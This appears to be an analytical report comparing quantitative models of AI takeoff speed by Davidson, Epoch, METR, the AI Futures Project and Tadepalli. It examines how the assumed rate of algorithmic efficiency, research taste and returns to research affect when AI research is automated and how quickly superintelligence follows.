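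In the median case, better algorithms contribute 0.8 of the 1.3 orders of magnitude of growth per year, cheaper compute 0.2 and higher spending 0.3. The 0.8 is twice the pace of the previous decade (0.4, or a doubling every 9 months) because AI would already be helping with research. If we keep that factor of two and the other contributions, but vary the doubling time before AI's help from 3 to 24 months, takeoff lasts between 1.2 and 4.4 years. With doubling times of 6 to 12 months, it lasts 2.1 to 3.2 years. The full eightfold range of doubling times changes the length of takeoff by a factor of 3.6, compared with a factor of 8 for the eightfold range of distances.

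The evidence about distance is weak. Davidson guesses that it might take two more improvements as big as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, so two such improvements would be five orders of magnitude. The relationship between brain size and intelligence in humans and animals suggests about two orders of magnitude.

The GPT comparison also depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency is assumed to improve. GPT-3 appeared 15 months after GPT-2, so if algorithms improved in between, the jump in effective compute was larger than 300-fold. With a doubling time of 9 months, two such jumps would add up to six orders of magnitude instead of five. Faster software progress would then increase both the distance to cover in effective compute and the speed of covering it, and the two effects would partly cancel.

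### How automation speeds up the crossing

The full model replaces the average speed with a simulation. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, its core is three production functions, one for goods and services, one for hardware research, and one for software research. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of the tasks in each.

If AI can do half the tasks in a research project, people can concentrate on the other half and double their output on those tasks. Output on the automated half can grow much more because many copies of the AI can work at once, but the human half increasingly limits the project. Davidson's formula gives an overall speed-up between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³, where x is the automated share. Automating half the tasks therefore makes research 2 to 8 times as productive, and automating three quarters makes it 4 to 64 times as productive.

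In the best-guess scenario, takeoff lasts about 12 years with human investment alone, but AI automation shortens it to about 5. In the median results of Davidson's 10,000 simulations, software efficiency doubles every 2.9 years a decade before full automation, every 1.2 years two years before, and about every ten weeks in the final year. The rate of efficiency improvement that researchers measure today therefore determines how fast software improves at the start of takeoff, but by the end automation has made that improvement more than ten times faster.

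The median takeoff in the simulations lasts 2.9 years, with a tenth of simulations giving less than 0.8 years and a tenth more than 12.5. The median also depends on the definition of takeoff. *Monte Carlo analysis*, a page on the model's interactive website, gives a median of 4.3 years for going from 20% to 100% automation of AI research and development, but 2.1 years for going from AI that doubles the world's cognitive output to AI that multiplies it by ten. This twofold difference is larger than the effect of changing the original doubling time from 6 to 12 months in the median case above.

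### Davidson's ranking of inputs

Davidson also moved each input from a conservative value to an aggressive one while holding the others fixed. He ranked the inputs by their effect on takeoff speed:

1. The compute needed to train AI that can do every task
2. The distance from 20% to 100% automation
3. The penalty for doing research in parallel
4. Returns to software research
5. How much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy
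6. How far the remaining human tasks hold research back
7. How far AI can make up for less training by thinking for longer

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this a superficial sensitivity analysis, which is fair. The ranking depends on the chosen ranges, and varying one input at a time ignores the correlations that Davidson built into his simulations. For example, if full automation needs little compute, the gap between the compute needed for 20% and for 100% automation must also be small.

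In the Full Takeoff Model, the penalty for parallel research ranks above returns to software in importance, but the parallel-labour exponent hardly matters in Forethought's central case. This is probably because Forethought samples the initial speed-up separately, whereas in the Full Takeoff Model the penalty helps determine how much research speeds up when AI adds a lot of labour.

The doubling time of software is missing from the ranking because the model has no separate input for it. Davidson assumed that software had been doubling every 2.5 years, compared this with growth in research spending, and estimated returns of 1.25. The model then multiplies these returns by future growth in research input. Once investors recognise AI's potential, that input grows by about 25% a year, so software grows by about 31% a year before any help from AI. (Davidson's percentages are continuous rates,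 so this means a doubling every 2.2 years.)

### Inputs overtaken since 2023

Davidson took his 2.5-year doubling time from an earlier forecast. He knew that most measured doubling times were between one and two years, but chose 2.5 as a conservative assumption about algorithms for AI that can do every task. He wrote that assuming a shorter doubling time would make such AI arrive two to five years earlier and speed up takeoff.

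A doubling time of 9 months, or about 0.40 orders of magnitude a year, is now a better central estimate for algorithmic efficiency. In Davidson's rough calculation without AI automation, raising software's contribution from 0.13 to 0.40 orders of magnitude a year shortens the takeoff from eight years to a little over five.

The full model can incorporate the faster rate in two ways. If research input still grows by 25% a year, returns have to rise from 1.25 to about 3.7. If returns stay at 1.25, research input has to grow by about 0.74 log points a year, or roughly double annually. Both versions produce the same progress before automation, but afterwards, a tenfold increase in cumulative research input doubles software about 12 times in the first and only 4 times in the second.

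The evidence favours the second version. Staff numbers at AI companies have grown by about 0.86 log points a year, which with a 9-month doubling time gives returns of 1.07. Davidson's estimates of software progress and research growth were both too low by a factor of three or four. Returns are the ratio of the two, so the errors almost cancelled, and his estimate of returns has held up much better than his estimate of the pace of software progress.

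Other inputs are also out of date. Davidson discarded simulations that implied AI could already automate more than 5% of AI research, but Anthropic reported 26% for August 2026.

Davidson used a different efficiency rate for the period after full automation. He assumed that software was doubling about once a year and that AI would increase research labour by more than a factor of ten. He concluded that the first doubling would take a month or less and that superintelligence would probably arrive within a year. With the 2.5-year doubling time he used for the earlier period, and the same speed-up, the first doubling would take about two and a half months.

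The full-length version of his study, *Takeoff speeds report*, puts the chance of self-sustaining acceleration at fixed compute at about 65%, and guesses that it would last for two to three orders of magnitude. It also describes a test of whether software progress depends on hardware growth, which compared a 1998 chess program with one from 2021. The newer program matched the older one with about 100 times less compute at the old level of hardware, and about 500 times less at a level 100 times higher. Over 23 years, that means a doubling time of about 3.5 years at the lower level and 2.6 years at the higher one, so the choice of hardware changes the measured rate by about a third.

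### Adding the rest of the economy

Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025) connects automation to investment in more detail. As AI automates more work, output grows, and some of that output pays for more compute, which allows further automation. In a review of the model, *Comments from Ryan*, Greenblatt considers it better than earlier models at showing how money from automation funds new chip factories.

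In a model like this, faster efficiency growth also shortens the transition indirectly, because earlier automation pays for more compute. But *GATE* includes adjustment costs, which make it expensive to expand computing capacity or other capital quickly. These costs should limit how much the transition shortens when software progress speeds up, because factories take time to build even if better algorithms can spread at once.

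*GATE* lets users change the returns to research separately from the growth rate of software. They can also change the limits on hardware efficiency and the requirements for full automation. The model projects automation and economic growth rather than the arrival of superintelligence, so its results are not directly comparable with Forethought's.

### METR's simpler model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Thomas Kwa published in February 2026, reduces the AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to 8. Using the same symbols as for Forethought's model, its equations are:

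dS/dt = K (L/(1 − f))^p C^ζ S^(1−β)

f = 1/(1 + (E/(CS))^v)

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each of those gets L/(1 − f) labour. The tasks AI does are never a bottleneck, and f stays below 1. The exponent ζ measures how strongly research speeds up with more compute, and K sets the initial pace.

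The second equation links efficiency to automation. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v determines how quickly automation rises after that. Kwa calls most of the inputs educated guesses:

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25–50% |
| Growth in effective compute needed to go from 50% to 73% automation | 4.5- to 67-fold |
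| Difficulty exponent (β) | 0.3–1 |
| Total exponent on labour and compute (p + ζ) | 0.8–1 |
| Labour's share of that total | 12–35% |
| Human labour | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |

Fivefold growth a year is a doubling every 5.2 months, slightly faster than the central range of 6 to 12 months. Kwa measures both the growth rate and the level of automation in January 2026, so the model doesn't count the same AI help twice.

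The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. By 2035, in most simulations, software efficiency has risen by a factor of 1,000 to 10 million, and research output is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level.

These results concern timelines, not takeoff. Kwa does not model the superhuman research judgement that drives the later part of the AI Futures Model, and warns that takeoff could be faster if such judgement makes research much more efficient. The chosen input ranges also rule out a software intelligence explosion. With staff and compute fixed, a doubling of software can multiply the labour on each remaining task by at most 1.6, which makes progress at most 1.18 times as fast. Even with the lowest β, the growing difficulty of research divides the pace by 1.23, so progress would slow under every combination of inputs.

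### The rate that METR holds fixed

METR tested sensitivity by fixing one input at a time at different values and sampling the others from their ranges. A high β and a slow rise in automation delayed 99% automation the most. Either could delay the median date to around 2034 or later, but a date after 2036 would generally require both. The other inputs had modest effects. Labour's share mattered little because automation expands labour while growing budgets expand compute, so research speeds up either way.

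Kwa names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two key uncertainties, alongside the link between effective compute and automation. But the model uses a single value for efficiency growth, so the sensitivity analysis cannot show the effect of varying it. The next table shows this effect, based on approximate solutions to the equations with the other inputs at the middle of their ranges. In the second column of dates, β also varies, because it is estimated as the growth of research input divided by the growth of efficiency.

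| Doubling time in January 2026 | 99% automation if β stays at 0.65 | β from the ratio | 99% automation if β changes too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Mid-2032 | 0.29 | Mid-2029 |
| 5.2 months (METR's value) | Early 2033 | 0.50 | Late 2031 |
| 12 months | Early 2034 | 1.16 | About 2037 |

With β fixed, a fourfold range of doubling times moves the date by only a year and a half. Even a doubling time of 24 months delays it to late 2034. Slow progress at the start leaves more easy improvements for later, and growing compute and staff keep pushing research forward. The growth rate of software therefore approaches a level that depends on β and the growth of these inputs, whatever the starting pace. In Forethought's model, by contrast, compute doesn't grow, and the length of a takeoff without limits is exactly proportional to the doubling time.

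If β changes as well, the same fourfold range moves the date by nearly eight years, because slow progress so far then implies a higher β for the years ahead. METR's range for β covers most of the values in the table. Some of the sensitivity that METR attributes to diminishing returns may therefore reflect uncertainty about how fast efficiency has improved.

The estimate of v can offset an error in the assumed growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Kwa suggests measuring v by comparing AI's effect on researchers' productivity at different times. Suppose such studies found that automation had risen from 27% to 50% in a year. If effective compute had grown 13-fold over that year (fivefold from software and 2.6-fold from hardware), the model would predict 73% automation after another 13-fold increase. If software efficiency had only doubled, effective compute would have grown 5.2-fold, and the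 model would predict 73% after another 5.2-fold increase. Both versions predict 73% automation a year later if growth continues at the same rate, so the error would hardly affect the near-term forecast.

Anthropic's figures suggest that automation can rise much faster than this. On the scale METR's equation uses, the rise from 1% to 26% in about five months was nine or ten times as fast as the equation's central inputs imply. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic counts work that AI did with only broad oversight, while METR's f includes tasks that AI does as part of a person's project. A company might also hand over many tasks at once when it starts to trust a new model. But if the faster pace reflects what AI can do, the assumed link between efficiency and automation needs correcting more urgently than the assumed efficiency rate.

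## What changes if better research judgement drives the takeoff?

The AI Futures Model, which Kwa simplified, divides AI research into two kinds of work. Coding covers everything needed to implement and run experiments. Research taste is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from their results. METR's simplified version leaves out superhuman taste, but in the full model, taste drives the fastest takeoffs.

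A company with fixed compute can run only so many experiments. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, who helped develop the model, recalls that even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about 15-fold in it. Better research judgement gets around this limit because researchers who choose experiments five times as well learn five times as much from the same compute.

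The AI Futures Project contrasts this approach with Forethought's, which relies mainly on efficiency at fixed performance and converts new capabilities into extra parallel workers. The AI Futures Project considers parallel workers a much less natural unit than the quality of research taste.

### From automated coder to superintelligence

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace the leading company's entire coding staff |
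| Superhuman AI researcher | Match the company's best researcher in taste, and replace all its human researchers |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the best researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the company's median researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

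Takeoff here starts earlier than in Forethought's model, because people may still be choosing the experiments when coding becomes fully automated.

### When taste alone can speed up progress

The model's central equations are

R = T × X

dS/dt = K R S^(1−β)

R is research effort, T is taste, and X is experiment throughput, which combines coding labour with experiment compute. The second equation is the usual law of motion for software efficiency, S, where K is a constant. At the model's median β of 0.315, accumulated research effort must roughly double to raise efficiency tenfold.

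AI's research taste improves with effective compute. In the model, m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, and its median is 0.248. At that median, with compute and coding held fixed, each doubling of efficiency improves taste by 19%, but research also gets harder, which divides the pace of progress by 1.24. Progress speeds up only if m is greater than β, a case the authors call a taste-only singularity.

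The ratio m/β plays the same role as r in Forethought's model. Its median value is 0.79, compared with Forethought's 1.2. Each doubling of taste takes

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the one before, which is about 1.2 in the median case. These are doublings of taste, not of efficiency. Taste doubles only once for every four doublings of efficiency, so each doubling of efficiency takes only about 5% longer than the last.

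Research taste accelerates by itself in 38% of simulations. Many of the others still reach superintelligence quickly, because the full model also includes growing compute and further gains from coding.

### How fast does taste improve?

The authors estimate m from two quantities. The first is the gap between ordinary and outstanding human researchers, which they base mostly on surveys. In the December 2025 version, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. The second is the taste slope, which measures how quickly AI moves up the human range of research taste as effective compute grows. The authors had no direct measurement of this slope, so they looked at how quickly AI had passed through the human range in other skills.

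In August 2026, they had early results from P-Zero Research's forthcoming test of research taste. On tasks with checkable answers, the model Opus 5 was about as good as human experts. Lifland raised both of his estimates. The table shows what this change implies for taste-driven progress, alongside the estimates of his co-authors Brendan Halstead and Daniel Kokotajlo. The last column keeps β at 0.315 throughout, although each author can choose other inputs that affect it.

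| Estimate | Taste slope | Top researcher relative to median | Length of each taste doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4 | 1.07 |
| Halstead, August | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August | 3 | 4 | 0.89 |

So modest disagreements about taste are enough to decide whether progress speeds up or slows down.

The model also extrapolates far beyond any human researcher. An AI nine standard deviations above the median would have about 45 times the median researcher's taste, and nobody knows whether ideas that good exist. In a survey of 12 people, the gain from each standard deviation was roughly constant within the human range, but that is weak evidence about what happens above it.

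One reader of the model's announcement objected that taste is a set of rules of thumb researchers learn from experiments, rather than a general ability, and that it becomes less useful as research moves into new areas. If so, AI couldn't keep improving its taste without running more experiments, and fixed compute would limit taste as well as coding.

### Where the efficiency rate enters

The assumed growth rate of algorithmic efficiency first affects β. Lifland told AXRP that the model simulates AI progress from about 2012 and uses this history to set β. For a given history of research effort, doubling the assumed efficiency rate halves β, which makes acceleration more likely.

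The rate also determines how fast effective compute grows, but some of this influence cancels out. The December version estimates how much effective compute an automated coder needs by extrapolating AI's time horizon, the length of coding tasks it can complete. The authors first match past time horizons to the effective compute available when each AI model came out. If they assume that efficiency grew faster, the same improvement in time horizons corresponds to a larger increase in effective compute, so an automated coder also needs more of it.

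For example, suppose that time horizons must double ten more times, and that each doubling takes 5.5 months. If physical compute and efficiency both double every 9 months, AI needs 3.7 orders of magnitude more effective compute to meet the requirement. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months instead, AI needs 5.5 orders of magnitude more, but effective compute also grows 1.5 times as fast. At constant growth rates, AI meets the requirement after 55 months in both cases.

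The cancellation is incomplete if growth rates change. If growth in physical compute immediately fell by half, the wait for the automated coder would be about 6.1 years with the slower efficiency rate and 5.5 years with the faster one, so halving the doubling time of efficiency would shorten the wait by only about 10%.

This also helps explain how models with very different rates can give similar dates. One author describes the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute. Under Forethought's assumption of tenfold growth a year, the same step would be about 250-fold. A model calibrated to the larger number has faster growth, but it also needs more effective compute to reach the next milestone.

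A similar cancellation should apply to taste, because the evidence on how quickly AI passed through the human range is in calendar time. If effective compute was growing faster than we thought, AI needed more doublings to cover the same range, so m should be lower. The next table shows how long each doubling of taste takes relative to the previous one, starting from the median values of m and β and assuming that physical compute has been doubling every 9 months.

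| Doubling time of efficiency | m and β both fixed | Only β re-estimated | m and β both re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 1.2 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| 9 months | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 18 months | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

When both are re-estimated, m/β depends on software's share of the growth in effective compute. That share is two thirds in the top row, half in the middle row and one third in the bottom row, so it varies only twofold while the efficiency rate varies fourfold. The fastest rate is still just high enough to make taste accelerate.

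The starting pace is less sensitive too. Without any speed-up from automation, the first doubling of taste would take about 36 months if efficiency doubled every 9 months. Halving the efficiency doubling time to 4.5 months and re-estimating m would shorten this by only a quarter, to about 27 months. A modeller who changes the efficiency rate and β but keeps the old m will therefore overstate the effect.

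### The authors' own sensitivity analysis

With Lifland's inputs from December 2025, the AI Futures Project's model gives a 26% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year and a 43% chance that it lasts less than three years. In the median simulation, takeoff lasts about five years. Lifland's own forecast gives higher chances, 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

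The authors' published sensitivity analysis separates the date of the automated coder from the length of the takeoff that follows. The date depends most on three inputs:

- how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last
- how long a doubling takes now
- how long a time horizon an automated coder needs

The length of takeoff is especially sensitive to the taste slope. Several other inputs can also stretch it beyond six and a half years, including the growth rate of software efficiency in 2024 (through its effect on β), the gap between median and top researchers, the automated coder's initial taste, and how much research slows when experiment compute is cut.

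The efficiency rate is therefore an important input in this model, but the taste slope matters more. The slope is also harder to estimate, because researchers have measured efficiency for years and have only begun to test taste.

### A later start can make takeoff slower

Inputs that seem to affect only when takeoff starts can also change how long it lasts. On the model's website, a reader changed the setting for how much easier each time-horizon doubling gets. Takeoff lasted 2.7 years at 0.90, where each doubling takes 10% less effective compute growth than the last, and more than four years at 1.00, where every doubling is equally hard.

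One of the authors suspected that the later start was responsible, because the model assumes that compute and research staff will grow more slowly by then. He tested this by delaying the automated coder in different ways:

| Setting changed | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each time-horizon doubling almost as hard as the last (0.99) | January 2040 | March 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
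| Current time-horizon doubling time raised to 9.5 months | December 2039 | February 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Three time-horizon settings changed together | August 2040 | November 2044 | 4 years 3 months |

Takeoff lasted almost equally long each time, which supports his explanation. He later noticed that a higher requirement for the automated coder also makes coding automation rise more gradually with effective compute, which could be another cause. He guessed that slower compute growth had the larger effect, but didn't separate the two effects.

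The doubling time in this experiment is for time horizons, not algorithmic efficiency. Slower growth in time horizons directly delays the arrival of the automated coder, whereas most of the effect of slower efficiency growth on the arrival date cancels out.

The 2026 updates changed the start date more than the length of takeoff. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the time-horizon doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 in Kokotajlo's forecast and 4.5 in Lifland's. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one. His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for top-expert-dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the gap between the two milestones changed little.

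In August, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to forecast the automated coder, one based on revenue and one on coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes software engineers). A simple version of the uplift method needs no algorithmic efficiency rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the uplift was already 2, that the uplift minus 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months.

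The August version also simulates the time needed to train new AI models during takeoff. This makes takeoff somewhat slower and reduces the chance of a very fast one.

### The AI 2027 forecast

The same group's earlier forecast, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), did not use an explicit efficiency rate even for takeoff itself. It accompanied *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next with fixed compute and no help from AI, then divided that time by the speed-up that AI would provide.

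| Step | Time with human researchers only | Speed-up at start and end | Median time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

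The starting point is a superhuman coder, a more demanding milestone than an automated coder. A superhuman coder must be as useful as 30 copies of every human coder, all working 30 times as fast.

Most of these numbers come from judgements or small surveys. The 19 years, for example, come from assuming that it would take 10 years of research to automate a median researcher and 5 more to match the best one, a 1.5-fold increase in accumulated research. A superintelligent researcher is twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median, so accumulated research has to grow by 1.5 squared, from 15 years to about 34, which takes 19 more years. The 95 years are much more uncertain, with an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million.

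The overall median forecast was about one year from superhuman coder to superintelligence. A different efficiency rate would affect this forecast only if it changed the authors' estimates of the human-only times. If human researchers would make progress half as fast as the authors assumed, every human-only time would double, and so would the length of takeoff.

This method accounts for research getting harder, because it compares people and AI working on the same problems. Lifland explained to AXRP that the accompanying forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive left out diminishing returns and assumed that a lasting twofold speed-up in research would permanently double the growth rate of efficiency. Correcting this helped move the forecast date of full coding automation later.

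The authors attribute most of the slower takeoff in the new model to a lower estimate of how quickly research taste improves. The *AI 2027* forecast implied that each doubling of AI's research speed-up would take about 0.7 times as long as the last. Taste accelerates that fast in only 17% of the December simulations. Growing compute offsets some of the slowdown, and the new model still gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median.

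### Model structure or better inputs?

In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about particular inputs. The efficiency rate is an example, since part of its effect cancels out in the AI Futures Model but not in Forethought's model without limits.

But the lower estimate of how quickly taste improves slowed takeoff within the authors' framework, and their August estimates of taste fall on both sides of the threshold for acceleration. Researchers can also test some of the structural assumptions. Lifland suggests measuring how well AI predicts the results of experiments or proposes new ones, and how quickly this improves as AI becomes generally more capable. Repeating these tests in unfamiliar areas of research would show whether taste carries over or must be relearned from new experiments.

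## Which measurement decides whether progress accelerates at all?

Research taste is hard to measure, so Tadepalli builds a model from things that are easier to observe: how much of AI research AI can do, and how much compute that takes. Tadepalli uses it to predict whether progress would keep accelerating if compute and human staff stayed fixed.

Most growth models treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In the new model, research consists of many complementary tasks, and speed at one task only partly makes up for slowness at another. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is AI's output on them per unit of compute.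 Getting better at a task that AI can already do counts as a gain in efficiency, because the model treats an AI that does a task very well as equivalent to one that does it adequately using little compute.

### Two ceilings on research

Let L be the number of human researchers, X the AI labour that the available compute can supply (measured in researcher-equivalents), α the share of tasks AI can do, and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Research output, R, then has two ceilings:

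R ≤ L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

R ≤ L + X

The first limit on research output comes from the tasks that only people can do. At the baseline σ of 0.61, if AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises output to only about 6 times what people could achieve alone. If AI can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370 times. The second limit is the total supply of labour. If AI labour is equivalent to nine times the human staff, output can't rise more than tenfold, however many tasks AI can do, because being able to do more tasks only spreads the same AI labour more widely.

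For acceleration to last, both ceilings have to rise faster than research gets harder. Tadepalli writes the two conditions as ratios of growth rates:

r_E = g_ν/g_R > 1

r_C = g_α/((1 − σ)g_R) > 1

Here g_ν is the growth rate of efficiency, g_R is the growth rate of research input, and g_α is the rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks. The efficiency returns, r_E, are the usual returns to research, applied to the efficiency of running AI. The capability returns, r_C, include the factor 1 − σ because the first ceiling responds strongly to the human-only share. At the baseline, cutting that share by 1% raises the ceiling by about 2.6%.

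These conditions apply to the long run. If only the capability condition holds, progress can still speed up for a while as AI takes over more tasks, then slow once AI labour becomes the scarce input.

### Working out the baseline

Efficiency grows by 0.92 log points per year and cumulative research input by 0.86, a ratio of 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research input therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to sustain the pace of progress.

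Capability takes more steps to estimate because no public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it published only the totals. Tadepalli therefore uses METR's time horizon, the task length at which AI succeeds half the time, and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer.

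The next step is to find how much research work consists of long tasks. Tadepalli fits a Pareto curve to METR's measurements of how long tasks take people. On this curve, the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k), where k is 1.31. Each doubling of the time horizon then automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work.

According to METR (2026), the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or 1.93 log points a year. Software accounts for an estimated 46% of this growth, and only that part would continue with compute fixed. With unrounded inputs, the capability returns are

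r_C = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93)/((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) = 3.45

In other words, software progress alone shrinks the human-only share by about 69% a year, and the condition requires only 28%.

### Pooling four efficiency rates

The 0.92 combines four published estimates. The second column of numbers gives each estimate's standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, which Tadepalli derives from the estimate's confidence interval.

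| Estimate | Log points a year | Log standard deviation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference prices, net of hardware | 1.17 | 0.45 | 1/2 |
| Pretraining of language models | 0.99 | 0.30 | 1/6 |
| Computer vision | 0.92 | 0.47 | 1/6 |
| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.30 (borrowed) | 1/6 |

Inference prices get half the weight because they come closest to the right quantity. The scale-independent estimate has no published interval, so Tadepalli gives it the standard deviation of the pretraining estimate.

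The weighted average of the four rates is 0.92, and the weighted average of their standard deviations is 0.40. The simulation draws the efficiency rate from a log-normal distribution with that median and spread, so 95% of draws lie between 0.42 and 2.02. It draws the other five inputs independently from their own ranges.

### Results

| Returns | Baseline | Median draw | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
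|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Progress accelerates in 49% of 200,000 draws. Efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80% of draws. Efficiency alone prevents acceleration in 37% of draws, capability alone in 7%, and both in 7%. Tadepalli does not treat the 49% as a probability because it depends on ranges chosen to span noisy historical evidence.

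Progress accelerates in none of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. This is because research input grows by 0.64 to 1.15 log points a year in the simulation, and an efficiency rate below that range always fails the efficiency condition. A rate above the range always passes, so only capability can then prevent acceleration.

This range corresponds to doubling times of about 7 to 13 months, which covers most of the central range of 6 to 12 months for algorithmic efficiency. The next table gives approximate results for fixed doubling times, with the other inputs varying as before.

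| Doubling time of efficiency | r_E at baseline input growth | Draws with acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.61 | 85% |
| 8 months | 1.21 | 71% |
| 9 months | 1.07 | 55% |
| 10 months | 0.97 | 40% |
| 12 months | 0.81 | 12% |

A two-month error in the doubling time can move this result by 30 percentage points. The same error would change the length of takeoff by perhaps a quarter if returns were fixed. Even a perfect measurement might not help much, because if the doubling time turned out to be exactly 9 months, acceleration would be about as uncertain as before.

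Tadepalli calculates that a policy lowering the baseline efficiency returns by about 6% would rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the model. But the 95% interval for those returns is so wide that regulators could not tell whether the policy had worked or whether it was needed.

### Reading the ranking

| Input | First-order Sobol index |
|---|---|
| Efficiency rate | 0.45 |
| Growth of research input | 0.11 |
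| Distribution of task lengths (k) | 0.02 |
| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 0.02 |
| Software's share of time-horizon growth | 0.01 |
| Growth of time horizons | 0.00 |
| All inputs except the efficiency rate, jointly | 0.24 |

The efficiency rate alone accounts for 45% of the variance, its interactions with other inputs account for 31%, and everything else accounts for 24%. The interactions arise mostly because the efficiency condition compares two growth rates, and knowing one of them often isn't enough to tell which is larger.

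Returns to research don't appear in this table because the model calculates them from two of the inputs, the efficiency rate and the growth of research input. The table therefore doesn't show that the efficiency rate matters more than returns. If the efficiency returns were a separate input, learning them would remove about three quarters of the variance. The 0.45 measures how much the efficiency rate matters through the estimate of returns, because the rate's other role, setting the pace at which takeoff starts, has no effect on whether progress accelerates.

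A 1% rise in the efficiency rate has the same effect on r_E as a 1% fall in the growth of research input, but the efficiency rate scores four times as high because its assumed range is much wider. The narrower range for research input may understate the uncertainty about it. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the whole sector, not just the leading companies, grow by only about 23% a year, or 0.21 log points. Using that growth rate would put r_E at 4.4, far outside the simulated interval.

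The outcome is also either yes or no, even when takeoff would last almost equally long in both cases. An r of 1.01 counts as acceleration and an r of 0.99 does not. With a 9-month doubling time, an initial speed-up of 8 and a parallel-labour exponent of 0.3, the takeoff formula gives 22 months for a million-fold improvement when r is 1.01 and 23 months when it is 0.99. Knowing whether progress accelerates is therefore not enough to tell how much time society would have to prepare.

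### Other ways to combine the rates

Changing the weights affects the headline result more than it affects the ranking. The table gives approximate results for other ways of combining the same four estimates.

| Method | Central rate | Central r_E | Draws with acceleration | Index of the efficiency rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 0.92 | 1.07 | 49% | 0.45 |
| Equal weights | 0.79 | 0.92 | 37% | 0.46 |
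| Leave out the scale-independent estimate | 1.08 | 1.26 | 60% | 0.40 |
| Inference prices only | 1.17 | 1.36 | 63% | 0.39 |
| Geometric average, published weights | 0.71 | 0.83 | 29% | 0.49 |
| Draw from one source at a time | – | – | 49% | 0.52 |

The efficiency rate matters most in every case, but acceleration could be anywhere from unlikely to fairly likely. Much of that range depends on the scale-independent estimate, which probably deserves less weight because it leaves out so much algorithmic progress.

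The borrowed standard deviation is a smaller problem, since doubling it would raise the pooled one only from 0.40 to 0.45. Averaging the four spreads also ignores how far apart the estimates are. The scale-independent rate of 0.09 is almost six standard deviations below the pooled median, so 200,000 draws would almost certainly include nothing that low, even though one of the four sources reports it. The last row of the table corrects this by taking each draw from a single source, chosen at random according to the published weights. Acceleration is as common as before, because the extra slow draws balance the extra fast ones, but the efficiency rate becomes more important.

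Tadepalli also samples the efficiency rate independently of software's share of time-horizon growth, although both depend on how fast algorithms improve. If algorithms improved by only 0.42 log points a year, software's share would be about 22% instead of 46%, and the capability returns would fall to about 1.7. Linking the two inputs would therefore make the efficiency rate affect both conditions.

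### Mismatched dates

The ratio should compare progress with the effort that produced it, but the data for the two start at different times. The growth rate of research input is based on company staff since late 2022, while the inference estimate starts in 2024 and the three training estimates start around 2012.

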